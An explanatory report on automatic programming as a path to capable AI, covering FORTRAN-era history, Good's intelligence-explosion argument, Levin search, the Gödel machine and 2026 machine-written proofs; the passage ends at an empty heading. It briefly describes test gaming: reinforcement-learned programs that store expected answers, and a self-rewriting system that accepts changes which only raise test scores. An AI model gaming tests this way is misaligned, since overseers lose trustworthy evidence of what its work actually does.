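# Automatic programming as a route to capable AI, and how far hardware sets the pace

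## What automatic programming is and why hardware matters to it

Automatic programming is any method by which a machine produces a program from a less detailed statement of what someone wants. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1940s, at first to spare themselves clerical labour. Some also came to see it as a route to generally capable artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They reason that an AI system is itself a program, so a machine that programs well enough could write a better one. Progress by this route depends partly on hardware, because a program is of little use without a computer fast enough to test or run it.

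### How the meaning of the term moved

David Parnas, a software engineer who reviewed the field in 1985, knew of no paper on automatic programming older than one Saul Gorn wrote in the 1940s. Programmers at that time fed programs into computers on paper tape and punched the holes themselves. Gorn wanted them to write a short code such as CLA and leave the punching to the computer. Programmers now call such a translator an assembler and no longer think of it as automatic programming.

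By 1954 the term "automatic programming" covered several modest services. Some people meant short names for machine operations, as Backus (1981) recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, and others meant a system that fetched ready-made routines from a library and filled in the addresses. Compilers came next, translating formulas and statements in a programming language into the machine's own instructions. One of the most influential was FORTRAN, released in 1957 by an IBM team that John Backus led. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) presented FORTRAN as a form of automatic programming in which the user states a procedure in a natural and concise notation and the machine works out the instructions.

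A compiler still needs someone to supply the procedure, but the next shift in the meaning of "automatic programming" removed that requirement, at least in principle. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automatic programming*, in an entry from the 1970s, records that the term had come to include building the algorithm itself from a compact description of the problem, within some fixed class of problems. This is program synthesis, the branch of automatic programming that builds a program to meet a specification. A specification states what a program must do, in a form that someone can check the program against, and may be a logical formula or a set of examples. For a program that finds the larger of two numbers x and y, it can require that the result be at least x, be at least y, and equal one of them. This specification gives no method for computing the result, so the synthesiser has to search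 for a program that meets it, such as "if x is at most y, return y, otherwise return x".

Most recent work on automatic programming relies on language models. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what precedes it, so it can write text, including computer code. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, using large amounts of data, until it performs well. Inference means running the trained model to get output. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs, tests and revises code over many steps. In early 2026 the creator of the database Redis, who writes as antirez, applied the old term "automatic programming" to work with such tools, but only when a person steers the design throughout. He contrasted this with "vibe coding", in which the person describes what they want in general terms and accepts the result. This report uses "automatic programming"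 for both.

*Automatic Programming*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at Austin, notes that "automatic" has in practice meant more automatic than whatever programmers were doing at the time. Parnas argued that automatic programming had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the programmer then had. In his view, writing a specification that describes an algorithm is itself programming, so little has changed, and if the specification doesn't describe an algorithm, the machine usually produces a very inefficient program.

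The first half of the dilemma still partly applies to coding agents. English instructions to an agent can run to many pages, and people debug and maintain them much as they would code. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, expected that people would have to craft the input to future systems carefully and keep it up to date. They also doubted that any specification could be complete. A few sentences can describe a withdrawal from a cash machine, but a complete account would have to cover every screen, every possible fault on the line to the bank and the response to each. The system must fill the gaps sensibly, which requires some knowledge of banking.

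But Parnas's remark fits less well where the agent chooses the method. If someone asks an agent to make a program run twice as fast and gets back an algorithm they had never heard of, they have stated a goal and the agent has done the design. That isn't programming in a higher-level language in any useful sense. Cases like this are the ones that matter for the hope of reaching capable AI through automatic programming.

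### The argument from programming to capable AI

Backus had already described in 1958 how automatic programming and research on thinking machines could help each other. Devising an efficient program for a complex task takes something like thinking, so progress on thinking machines would improve automatic programming. Research on thinking machines, in turn, needs very large experimental programs that people could hardly write by hand. One of his examples was a program for proving geometry theorems, which FORTRAN was to expand from between 3,000 and 4,800 statements into about 16,000 machine instructions. In this account, people still write the AI, and better tools help them improve it.

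In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine of human ability, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) presented the version people now cite, which Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats as the basic argument for an "intelligence explosion". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is such an activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again.

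Good was writing about machines as a whole, and expected the first of them to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. For programs, the argument needs a few more steps:

1. Designing AI systems is intellectual work. This is close to true by definition, although the work also includes experiments, which take computers and time as well as thought.
2. An AI system is a program. This holds for present systems with a qualification. People write the procedure that trains a language model, and the procedure then sets the numbers that do most of the work, so a machine would improve such a system mainly by writing a better procedure or supplying better data.
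3. Better AI programs than today's are possible on computers that exist or that someone could build. This premise is empirical.
4. A machine can become good enough at programming to find one of them. This too is empirical.
5. It follows that a machine can write a better AI program than the best that people have written.
6. Each improved system finds the next improvement at least as readily as its predecessor found the last. This is empirical, and only the explosion needs it. A single machine-made improvement does not.

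In Good's version, the fourth premise follows automatically, because a machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at design. The only doubt is whether such a machine will ever exist. The programming version requires only that the machine be good at programming, even if it is poor at everything else. This weaker requirement has made the route appealing, but critics also target it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that recent models improved most on tasks whose answers a computer can check automatically, including coding, and that this does not show that they improved at the other abilities AI research requires, such as recognising that an approach has failed and starting again. If those abilities are separate from programming, premise 4 is too weak and needs "programming and research judgment" in place of "programming".

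The third premise has some support from ordinary experience. The Alignment Forum's entry *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence* gives programming as an example of what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. The entry's reason is that all known software seems improvable. This generalisation is reasonable but loose, because most programs have bugs and waste, and removing them need not make a program more intelligent. Against the sixth premise, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list four frictions: later discoveries may be harder to make than earlier ones, experiments need computers and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes take a long time. They conclude from preliminary and mixed evidence that these frictions may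 not be enough to prevent an explosion.

Good's predicted dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in the 1965 passage quoted in *Technological Singularity*, he considered an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century more probable than not. These errors suggest he misjudged how hard the problem was, but they don't affect his argument about what such a machine could do once built.

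The empirical premises leave three questions: how well machines can program now, whether software or hardware limits the arrival of capable AI, and when AI systems learn to program relative to other skills. The order matters because the route works only if programming comes fairly early. If machines learn to program well only after they can do nearly everything else, automatic programming is a result of capable AI, not a route to it.

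### Hardware progress, software progress and effective compute

Hardware shaped automatic programming from the start. Backus recalled that the early systems slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten, mostly because the machines had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point) and had to imitate it with long routines. These routines took so much time that other inefficiencies were hardly noticeable. IBM's 704 computer then built floating-point arithmetic into its circuits, making it ten times faster. This removed much of the reason for the older systems and exposed every remaining inefficiency in machine-made programs. Meanwhile, cheaper computers made automatic programming more valuable, because programmers already cost a computing centre at least as much as its machine, and their share of the bill grew as machines became cheaper.

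Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). Hardware progress is growth in compute through better, cheaper or more numerous chips. Software progress consists of better algorithms, data and training methods, and is measured by how much less compute is needed to reach the same capability. In a 1962 essay, Good wrote that work on AI was speeding up through improvements in computers and in programming techniques, "especially the latter". He allowed that programming alone might not be enough and that people might have to build machines structured more like the brain. Hardware and software progress also move at different speeds. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

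Effective compute combines them by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency gained through software progress. Suppose a laboratory acquires 4 times as many chips and also finds a training method that needs a third of the calculation for the same result. Its effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12, so it can now train models that would have needed 12 times the original chips under the original method. This calculation assumes that the efficiency gain is the same for every task and at every scale. A method that saves two thirds of the calculation on a small model may save a larger or smaller share on a large one, in which case no single number describes the gain.

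### Telling which input is the limit

People often call AI progress "software-limited" or "hardware-limited" without saying what would make the claim false. One test is to ask whether doubling compute or doubling programming effort (the skilled work, by people or machines, that goes into software) would bring capable AI sooner. Progress is hardware-limited if the answer is compute and software-limited if it is programming effort.

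Some invented figures show how this works. Let effective compute grow fourfold a year, with chips contributing a doubling and software efficiency another doubling. Twice the compute at every date means twice the effective compute at every date. Assume, generously, that twice the programming effort doubles the pace of software progress, so that efficiency grows fourfold a year instead of twofold. The time to capable AI then depends on how far away it is:

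| Effective compute needed, relative to today | No change | Twice the compute | Twice the programming effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 8 times | 18 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 64 times | 36 months | 30 months | 24 months |

Extra chips give a six-month head start however distant the goal is, whereas extra effort saves more time the further away the goal is. Even with the same rates of growth, a near goal is therefore limited by hardware and a distant one by software. In the middle row, the two limit progress equally. The table generously assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, which rarely happens, partly because they duplicate each other's work. If extra researchers helped less, the tie would move to a more distant goal.

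The answer could also be "both" for another reason. The figures above treat the inputs as separate, but researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use compute. If the two inputs are strict complements, like drivers and lorries, doubling only one achieves little, while doubling both achieves a lot. Time can also be the constraint. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, and more programmers or spare chips won't necessarily shorten it.

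Hardware can also limit running a system without limiting its invention, or the reverse. Backus thought in 1981 that far more powerful programming languages would already be in use if anyone had found a way to run them efficiently enough. Faster machines or better compilers could have eased that problem. In AI research, running the systems may be the easier part. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level and took as much compute to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Existing computers could then already run much more capable AI than anyone knows how to program, a situation called hardware overhang. Hardware could still limit the invention of such systems if the experiments needed to find better methods have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Chan and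 colleagues say the available data do not settle whether they do.

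## Ways of finding a program automatically, and what they cost

The hardware that automatic programming needs depends on how the machine looks for a program. A machine that tries candidates blindly runs out of computing power when the program it needs is more than a few lines long. Knowledge of programming lets it skip almost all candidates, but that knowledge has to come from people or from an earlier, often very large computation. Sorting a list of numbers into ascending order is a small enough task to show how the main methods work.

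### Extracting a program from a proof

Deductive synthesis turns programming into theorem proving. The user states the specification as a claim that an answer always exists: for every list, there is another list that contains the same items in ascending order. The machine then looks for a constructive proof, which shows how to build the second list and not merely that there must be one. For sorting, the proof can go like this:

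1. An empty list is already in order.
2. For any other list, set aside the first item, x. The remaining list is shorter, so assume that it has an ordered version.
3. Insert x into this ordered version. If x is no larger than the first item there, put x at the front. Otherwise leave that item in place and insert x into what follows it.

Every part of the proof corresponds to part of a program. The assumption about the shorter list becomes a recursive call, in which a function calls itself on a smaller input. The two cases in step 3 become an "if", and the list the proof builds becomes the output. The resulting program is insertion sort, a textbook algorithm, and it works on every list because the proof covers every list.

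The specification doesn't require the program to be fast, though, and insertion sort can take about 500,000 comparisons to sort 1,000 items. Another proof of the same theorem splits the list in half, sorts both halves and merges them. This proof yields merge sort, which takes at most about 9,000 comparisons. Finding even one proof takes a lot of computation, because many rules of inference may apply at each step and the number of possible proofs multiplies as they get longer.

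### Enumeration and counterexamples

A machine can also search without proofs, by listing programs from shortest to longest and checking each one. A small example is the task of sorting three numbers in a language with three instructions. Each instruction compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. A compares the first and second positions, B the first and third, and C the second and third. Because the instructions only compare and swap numbers, a program that sorts all six arrangements of 1, 2 and 3 will sort any three numbers.

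This language has one program with no instructions, three with one, nine with two and 27 with three. None of the thirteen programs with fewer than three instructions works. When the search tries the three-instruction programs in alphabetical order, the first to work is ABC, the nineteenth overall. Because every shorter program has failed, ABC is as short as possible. *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* (2015) gives the same guarantee for its own search, which moves to longer programs only after ruling out every program of the current length.

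The number of candidates soon becomes unmanageable. Sorting ten numbers in this way takes at least 29 instructions, and each can use any of 45 pairs of positions, so there are about 10^48 sequences of that length. As one remedy, *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* starts with a very restricted language and enlarges it only after the search fails. If the restricted language contains a solution, the search ends much sooner.

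Checking every candidate on every input is wasteful too. Counterexample-guided synthesis reduces this work by alternating between two procedures, one that proposes programs and one that looks for inputs on which they fail:

1. Begin with a single example, the list 2, 1, 3. The first program that sorts it is A.
2. Check A on all inputs. It fails on 1, 3, 2, so add that list to the examples. The first program that sorts both lists is AC.
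3. Check AC. It turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3, so add 3, 2, 1. The first program that sorts all three lists is ABC.
4. Check ABC. It has no failing input, so stop.

Three examples were enough to find a program that is right on all six arrangements. The method saves far more work when there are billions of possible inputs, particularly if the checker is a logic solver that can reason about all of them at once. Each failing case rules out the current program and every other program that makes the same mistake. But the proposing step still has to search an exponentially growing number of programs, and the checking step needs a complete specification because it has to recognise wrong answers on inputs that nobody listed.

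### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search scores each program instead of only marking it right or wrong. The machine starts with a population of random programs, scores them, discards the worst, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. On the three-number task, the score could be how many of the six arrangements a program sorts. The empty program scores 1 because one arrangement is already in order. A scores 2, AC scores 4, and inserting B in the middle gives ABC, which scores 6. Each program is one insertion away from the next, so the search can follow rising scores to ABC without trying every alternative.

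This works because partly correct programs earn partial credit. A password guess with five of six characters correct earns none. *The program is still there* (2026) measures this difference by coupling width, the largest number of choices in a program that must all change at once before the score changes. It proves a lower bound on how much any method must search if scores are its only information about candidates. If six choices with ten options each must all be right before the score changes, there are a million combinations, and the score can't help choose among them.

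Google's AlphaEvolve, a more recent system, has a language model propose the changes, so that fewer of them are senseless.

### Language models trained on code and on tests

A language model writes a program piece by piece rather than searching through programs in a fixed order. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it and repeats. The first stage of its training includes a huge amount of human-written code. Sorting functions are common in that code, so a model asked for one is likely to write an ordinary, correct version on the first attempt. For harder tasks, a user can generate many attempts, test them and keep one that passes. If one attempt in fifty is correct, it takes about fifty attempts on average to get a correct program.

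A second stage of training, reinforcement learning, uses the tests. The model writes several programs for the same task, and a computer runs each one on the tests. Suppose two out of eight sorting programs pass. Training then makes the choices that led to those two more likely and the choices in the other six less likely. After many thousands of tasks, the model writes passing programs more often, including for new tasks. People need to supply only tasks and tests, not example solutions, so the model can learn methods that no one has shown it.

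Coding agents also use tests within a single task, revising the program after each failure. This loop resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, but it uses a handful of tests instead of a complete check, so the resulting program is guaranteed only to pass those tests. Once trained, a language model needs fairly little computation per program, whereas enumeration needs an astronomical search for each one. But the training takes an enormous amount of computation, and enumeration needs no preparation.

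### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that works on any problem whose answers a computer can check, at a cost that is easy to calculate. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a guide to the field by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, introduces it with two algorithms. If nobody knows which one is faster on a given problem, run both at half speed, and the answer arrives in at most twice the time of the faster. Levin's search does the same with all possible programs, giving longer programs smaller shares of the time:

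1. Set a total budget of T steps.
2. Run every program up to log2 T bits long. A program of length l gets T / 2^l steps, so each extra bit halves its share.
3. Check each output. If none is a solution, double T and start again.

Suppose a program of L bits solves the problem, and running it and checking its answer take t steps. The program gets enough time once T reaches 2^L × t. Because T doubles each round, it may overshoot this value by up to a factor of two, and the budgets of all the earlier rounds add up to less than the last one. If no program's code is the beginning of another's, the shares in each round add up to no more than T, so the whole search takes fewer than 4 × 2^L × t steps. The factor of 4 matters little beside 2^L, so the bound is usually written as 2^L × t.

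In one theoretical sense nothing beats this. For a given problem, 2^L is a fixed number that doesn't grow with the size of the input, so Levin search is only a constant factor slower than the best program. But the constant is huge, and *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) identifies it as what limits the method in practice. The times below are for a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest scientific supercomputers, when the solution itself takes a million steps to run and check:

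| Length of the program, L | 2^L | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 10^12 | 1 second |
| 60 bits | about 10^18 | 13 days |
| 80 bits | about 10^24 | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 | 40 billion years |

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text. Doubling the speed of the hardware adds one bit to the length of program that the search can find in a given time, and a computer a thousand times faster adds ten bits, a little more than one character. Doubling a program's running time lengthens the search as much as adding one bit to its length.

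A better language can shorten the search far more. Suppose a sorting function takes 150 characters, or 1,200 bits at eight bits each. In a language with a built-in sorting routine, calling it might take 20 characters, or 160 bits. Knowing which programs are likely shortens the search even more. *Gigamachine* (2017) describes a generalised Levin search that allots time according to a program's probability P, rather than its length alone. The search then takes about t / P, where t is the program's running time. If a language model gives the 150-character function a probability of one in a thousand, the function takes about as long to find as a ten-bit program. Hardware speed would have to double about 1,190 times to achieve the same reduction.

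This is not quite a decisive argument that software matters more than hardware, because the model's knowledge of likely programs itself comes from a large amount of compute. On this account, training uses hardware to gain bits far more efficiently than blind search does. The saving also varies between programs. A model gives high probability to programs that resemble its training data, and a fundamentally better AI program may not resemble anything there. Nobody knows how improbable such a program is under the best current models, though that number would be very useful.

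The bound also treats t as if it were small, whereas *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, another paper by Hutter, points out that Levin search is effective only if checking an answer is fast. Checking a sorted list takes one pass, but checking a new method of training AI means training something with it. If one such test took 10^20 operations, a search over ten bits of design choices would take about 10^23 operations, and one over twenty bits about 10^26. The cost of each experiment then matters as much as the number of candidates, and cheaper hardware or a smaller experiment can reduce that cost.

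The bound is also an upper limit, and other methods can do better. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) considers even a tightened version rather loose, because many programs stop before they have used up their time. The bound assumes that the search starts from nothing on each problem. According to *Algorithmic Information Theory*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made the first practical variants of Levin search by choosing the language carefully, setting problems in order of difficulty and reusing routines from the easier ones. The lower bound in *The program is still there* is a firmer obstacle, but it covers only methods that learn about programs through their scores alone. A deductive system or a language model also uses the statement of the problem.

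### The Gödel machine

Hutter found a way to avoid multiplying the running time by 2^L. The algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* searches for proofs that some program solves the problem within some time limit, and runs only one fast program for any substantial period instead of giving every candidate a share of the time. The proof search adds an enormous but fixed amount to the running time.

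Schmidhuber used the same idea in 2003 for a program that rewrites itself. He named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, and it is the theoretical model of the route from programming to capable AI. It works as follows:

1. The machine begins with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs.
2. It has a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and the goal it should maximise.
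3. The proof searcher looks for one kind of theorem: that making a particular change to the code now would achieve more of the goal, on average, than leaving the code alone and searching on.
4. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the change. The change can affect any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

Step 3 compares making the change now with continuing the search, which might find a better change later. The machine accepts a change only if it can prove that making it now is better than searching further, and Schmidhuber showed that each accepted change is the best available choice given the axioms. This proof requirement makes the machine much safer than a system that accepts anything that looks like an improvement.

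It also makes the machine impractical. If the machine were sorting long lists with insertion sort, it might well prove that switching to merge sort would be worthwhile, since both algorithms have exact mathematical descriptions. Few improvements to AI are like this. Researchers adopt a new training method because models trained with it did better in experiments, and nobody has axioms about language, images or the world from which to derive that result in advance. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine can't in general prove that everything a successor with the same axioms proves will be true. And it has to find all these proofs by search, which takes time it could have spent on its task.

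Most attempts to build self-rewriting programs have therefore dropped the requirement to prove that each change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, for example, evaluates changes to its code by running the changed version on programming tests, which makes it a form of evolutionary search. This lets it find improvements that no one could prove, but it can also accept changes that only improve its test results.

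### The specification problem

All of these methods find a program that satisfies the task as stated, which may not be what the user wanted. Suppose someone wants a program that rewrites dates, and gives the example 05/05/2026 with the answer "5 May 2026". A program that reads the day first and one that reads the month first both fit the example, but they give different answers for 03/04/2026. More examples would settle this question, but an unlimited number of programs fit any finite set of examples, so other questions would remain open, such as what to do with 31/02/2026 or an empty field.

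When several programs pass the same tests, a search for short programs favors the simplest, on the assumption that simple programs are more likely to be right. A language model favors the program most people would want, on the assumption that the user wants the same. Both assumptions work well on ordinary tasks, but less well when the search optimizes directly for passing the tests. In reinforcement learning, a program that stores the expected answers to ten test lists earns the same reward as one that sorts the lists, and if storing answers is easier, training will encourage it.

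Formal specifications remove this ambiguity but can themselves be wrong. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The missing condition, that the output contain the same items as the input, is easy to forget because no human programmer would exploit its absence. Such mistakes are common even in specialists' work. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI can write programs along with proofs of their correctness. They found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

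Sorting is also unusual in having a specification shorter than the program. Rich and Waters's cash machine is more typical, because a full account of what it should do is about as long as the code and just as easy to get wrong. Some software may have no precise specification at all. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a program's database to a car's engine and its user interface to the car's seat, and there are guidelines and tastes for a good seat but no formula.

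Nobody has a definition of general intelligence that a computer could check, so an automatic search for a better AI program has to rely on substitutes such as benchmark scores or prediction error. A search through billions of candidates will find programs that do well on the substitute, whether or not they are more intelligent, so the choice of substitute matters more as the search gets stronger.

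### Machine-written proofs in 2026

Proof assistants are programs that check every step of a proof. Lean and Rocq are two of the most widely used. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs for them is one of the best uses of language models, because a model's mistakes do no harm when the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. In the late 1970s, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust proofs because other mathematicians read and reuse them, and that nobody would ever do so with long, dull proofs about programs. A small, trustworthy checker answers this objection, because nobody needs to read a proof it has accepted.

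*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) gives three reasons why engineers have become interested in formal verification after decades of thinking it useful only in niches. People no longer fully understand the programs that agents write for them, agents have made verification faster, and once writing code is very fast, the remaining gains lie in making sure it is correct.

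Proofs have become easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running the company's language model, Claude, took 11 days to write a 13-million-line proof of the theorem in Lean, with only occasional high-level instructions from a person. They produced about six billion tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), or roughly 460 for each line of the proof. A separate tool confirmed that the theorem they had proved was the one stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library. That check was possible because mathematicians already agreed on how to state the theorem, whereas most software has no agreed statement of what it should do.

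The largest verification project so far dealt with this by choosing a property that needs almost no specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Verification on this scale would once have been infeasible, since the seL4 operating system kernel alone took 20 person-years to verify.

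The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed arbitrary data to a library to find crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had such tests for all 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned each test into a mathematical statement that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library, and Rocq checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks. Testing could not have checked every possible input, because the number of inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

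A Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives the total as about 180 million lines of proof, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, which is more than 30 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

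The proofs don't show that the libraries do their job. A sorting library that always returned an empty list would pass, since it never crashes. The proofs also apply only to the chosen entry points, and to a model of a single-threaded program running under Linux on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when a program starts) and misbehaving hardware among the remaining risks. Where Claude patched a bug, the proof covers only the patched version. The 123 libraries also don't show how often Claude succeeds, because there are other programs it could not prove safe, and Anthropic is publishing specifications for those too.

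RISC-V is a further restriction, since most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. A proof about a library's RISC-V code doesn't carry over to the x86 version, which is a different sequence of instructions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof about a complete Linux program of this kind on x86. The work used frontier models and guidance from human experts. On either kind of processor, a large advantage of working on compiled code is that a compiler bug can't invalidate the proof.

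In two smaller parts of the Anthropic project, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes, and these parts show where a fuller specification can come from. For the compression code in the Linux kernel, a published standard already defined the correct behaviour, and Claude proved that the code follows it. For an interpreter that runs a subset of the Python language, Claude proved that the code matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The proof could not show that the description itself was right, so the project also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

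Security protocols have more demanding properties to prove, because cryptographers have spent decades defining what the protocols should guarantee. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. The proof covers conversations between two people. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* notes that the proof excludes group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from clues such as timing or power use.

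Errors can also lie in the software that verified code runs on. lean-zip is a compression library with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. The theorem would also hold for two functions that left the data unchanged, so other evidence is needed to show that the library compresses anything. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes an attempt to break the library with a Claude agent and over 105 million fuzz-test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the runtime worked properly.

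For this reason, Keles would like people to stop talking about "verified software" and instead name the properties someone has proved and the components the proof assumes to be correct. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, find in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They think that having a language model formalise a whole codebase is an excellent way to find bugs but can't yet establish that the code is correct.

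The same shift improves the prospects of the Gödel machine, but only to a limited extent. Long proofs are now feasible, so a self-improving system could plausibly verify that a faster version of its code computes the same results as the old one, and so speed itself up safely. To change what it computes, for instance by adopting a better way to learn, the system would still need a definition of "better" and axioms about the world in which the new version will work.

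## What past automatic programming systems achieved and what stopped them

If slow hardware held automatic programming back, the old systems should have started to work as computers got faster. A rough test is whether a thousand times more compute would have made each one work. Computers gained about that much every fifteen to twenty years for most of the period from the 1950s to 2022, so a system that passes the test was the right program built too early.

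### Compilers

FORTRAN is the clearest success of the period, and Rich and Waters thought it arguably a greater advance than anything in the 35 years after it. The compiler took about 18 person-years to write. Given a procedure, it produced machine instructions that ran nearly as fast as a good programmer's, and many scientists no longer had to hire a programmer to use a computer. Such systems had a modest aim. McCarthy wrote in *A Proposal for a Compiler*, a memo to MIT's computing centre, that the purpose of automatic coding was to shorten the wait between deciding on a computation and having the results.

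Simon (1986), in *Whether Software Engineering Needs to be Artificially Intelligent*, pointed out that compilers do nothing to structure an unstructured problem. Faster machines wouldn't have changed this. They would have let compilers optimize their output more, but would also have made that optimization less important.

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, divided software development into essential tasks, which are working out the concepts the program embodies, and accidental tasks, which are expressing those concepts in a language and fitting them to a machine. Compilers reduce the accidental work, so the share of a programmer's time it takes up limits how much more they can raise output. If that share is half, removing all of it only doubles output, and a tenfold gain is possible only if the share is at least nine tenths.

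### Friedberg's learning machine

In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a medical student working at IBM, tried to do without the procedure altogether. On an IBM 704 he simulated a very simple computer he called Herman, which ran programs of 64 instructions. A "teacher" set a task, such as computing the logical AND of two bits, and reported only whether each attempt succeeded. A "learner" then adjusted the program. By Friedberg's account, it favoured the instruction at each position that had most often accompanied success.

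The machine solved a few tasks of this size, but it failed several hundred thousand times before first solving one of the simplest. It took about a thousand times as long as picking programs at random would have, so switching off the learning would have helped Friedberg as much as a computer a thousand times faster. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he wasn't satisfied with how the successes came about, and compared himself to the first person who noticed paper sticking to a comb, on the way to discovering radio.

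Assigning credit to individual instructions was difficult. An instruction that copies a bit to location 12 is useful only if a later instruction reads location 12, so its average record over thousands of unrelated programs carries almost no information. The machine also changed its programs in steps too small to escape a bad one. In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried various fixes and concluded from comparison runs that grading individual instructions can aid learning, but even the improved system performed slightly worse than chance. They had more success dividing a problem into parts and solving the easy parts first, which required no grading of instructions.

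More compute would have helped little. Suppose one task takes 300,000 attempts, and a larger task consists of two such parts, with no credit for getting only one right. The larger task takes about 300,000 × 300,000, or 90 billion, attempts, which would be perhaps a million hours on the computers of the time. A machine a thousand times faster would cut that to six weeks, but a third part would multiply the attempts by 300,000 again and put the task back out of reach.

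### Synthesis by problem solving and by proof

Unlike Friedberg's system, Herbert Simon's heuristic compiler, from the early 1960s, started with knowledge of programming. It used the method of the General Problem Solver, an earlier program by Simon and his colleagues, which compared the present state with the goal, found a difference, and applied an operation known to reduce that kind of difference. Given the contents of some memory cells before and after a routine was to run, the compiler assembled a short routine to produce the change. RAND's *The Heuristic Compiler* presents the work as an investigation of the problem solving that programming involves. That description is fair, because the compiler was not a practical way to save labour. Describing the before and after states took about as much thought as writing a few instructions. The searches were short, so more compute would probably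 not have helped. The compiler needed more operations and an easier way to state problems.

Cordell Green's 1969 synthesiser was closer to what people now call program synthesis. Green, then at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), gave a theorem prover called QA3 some axioms about Lisp functions, and obtained a correct one-line insertion sort from its proof that every list has a sorted version. But the axioms already included the insertion step and a rule of induction suited to lists, which together make up most of the algorithm. SRI's *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems* conceded that designing algorithms was still largely up to the programmer, but said computers would inevitably take over the task.

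In a 1988 article, Rich and Waters blamed the combinatorial explosion for confining deductive methods to small problems. If there are ten plausible inferences at every step, a thousand times more compute extends a prover's search by three steps, but proofs about ordinary programs run to hundreds or thousands of steps. Provers did better when people gave them detailed knowledge of one subject. In the 1990s, NASA's Amphion used a prover to assemble Fortran programs for planetary geometry from a library of existing subroutines, relying on a hand-written theory of what each subroutine did.

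### Knowledge-based systems

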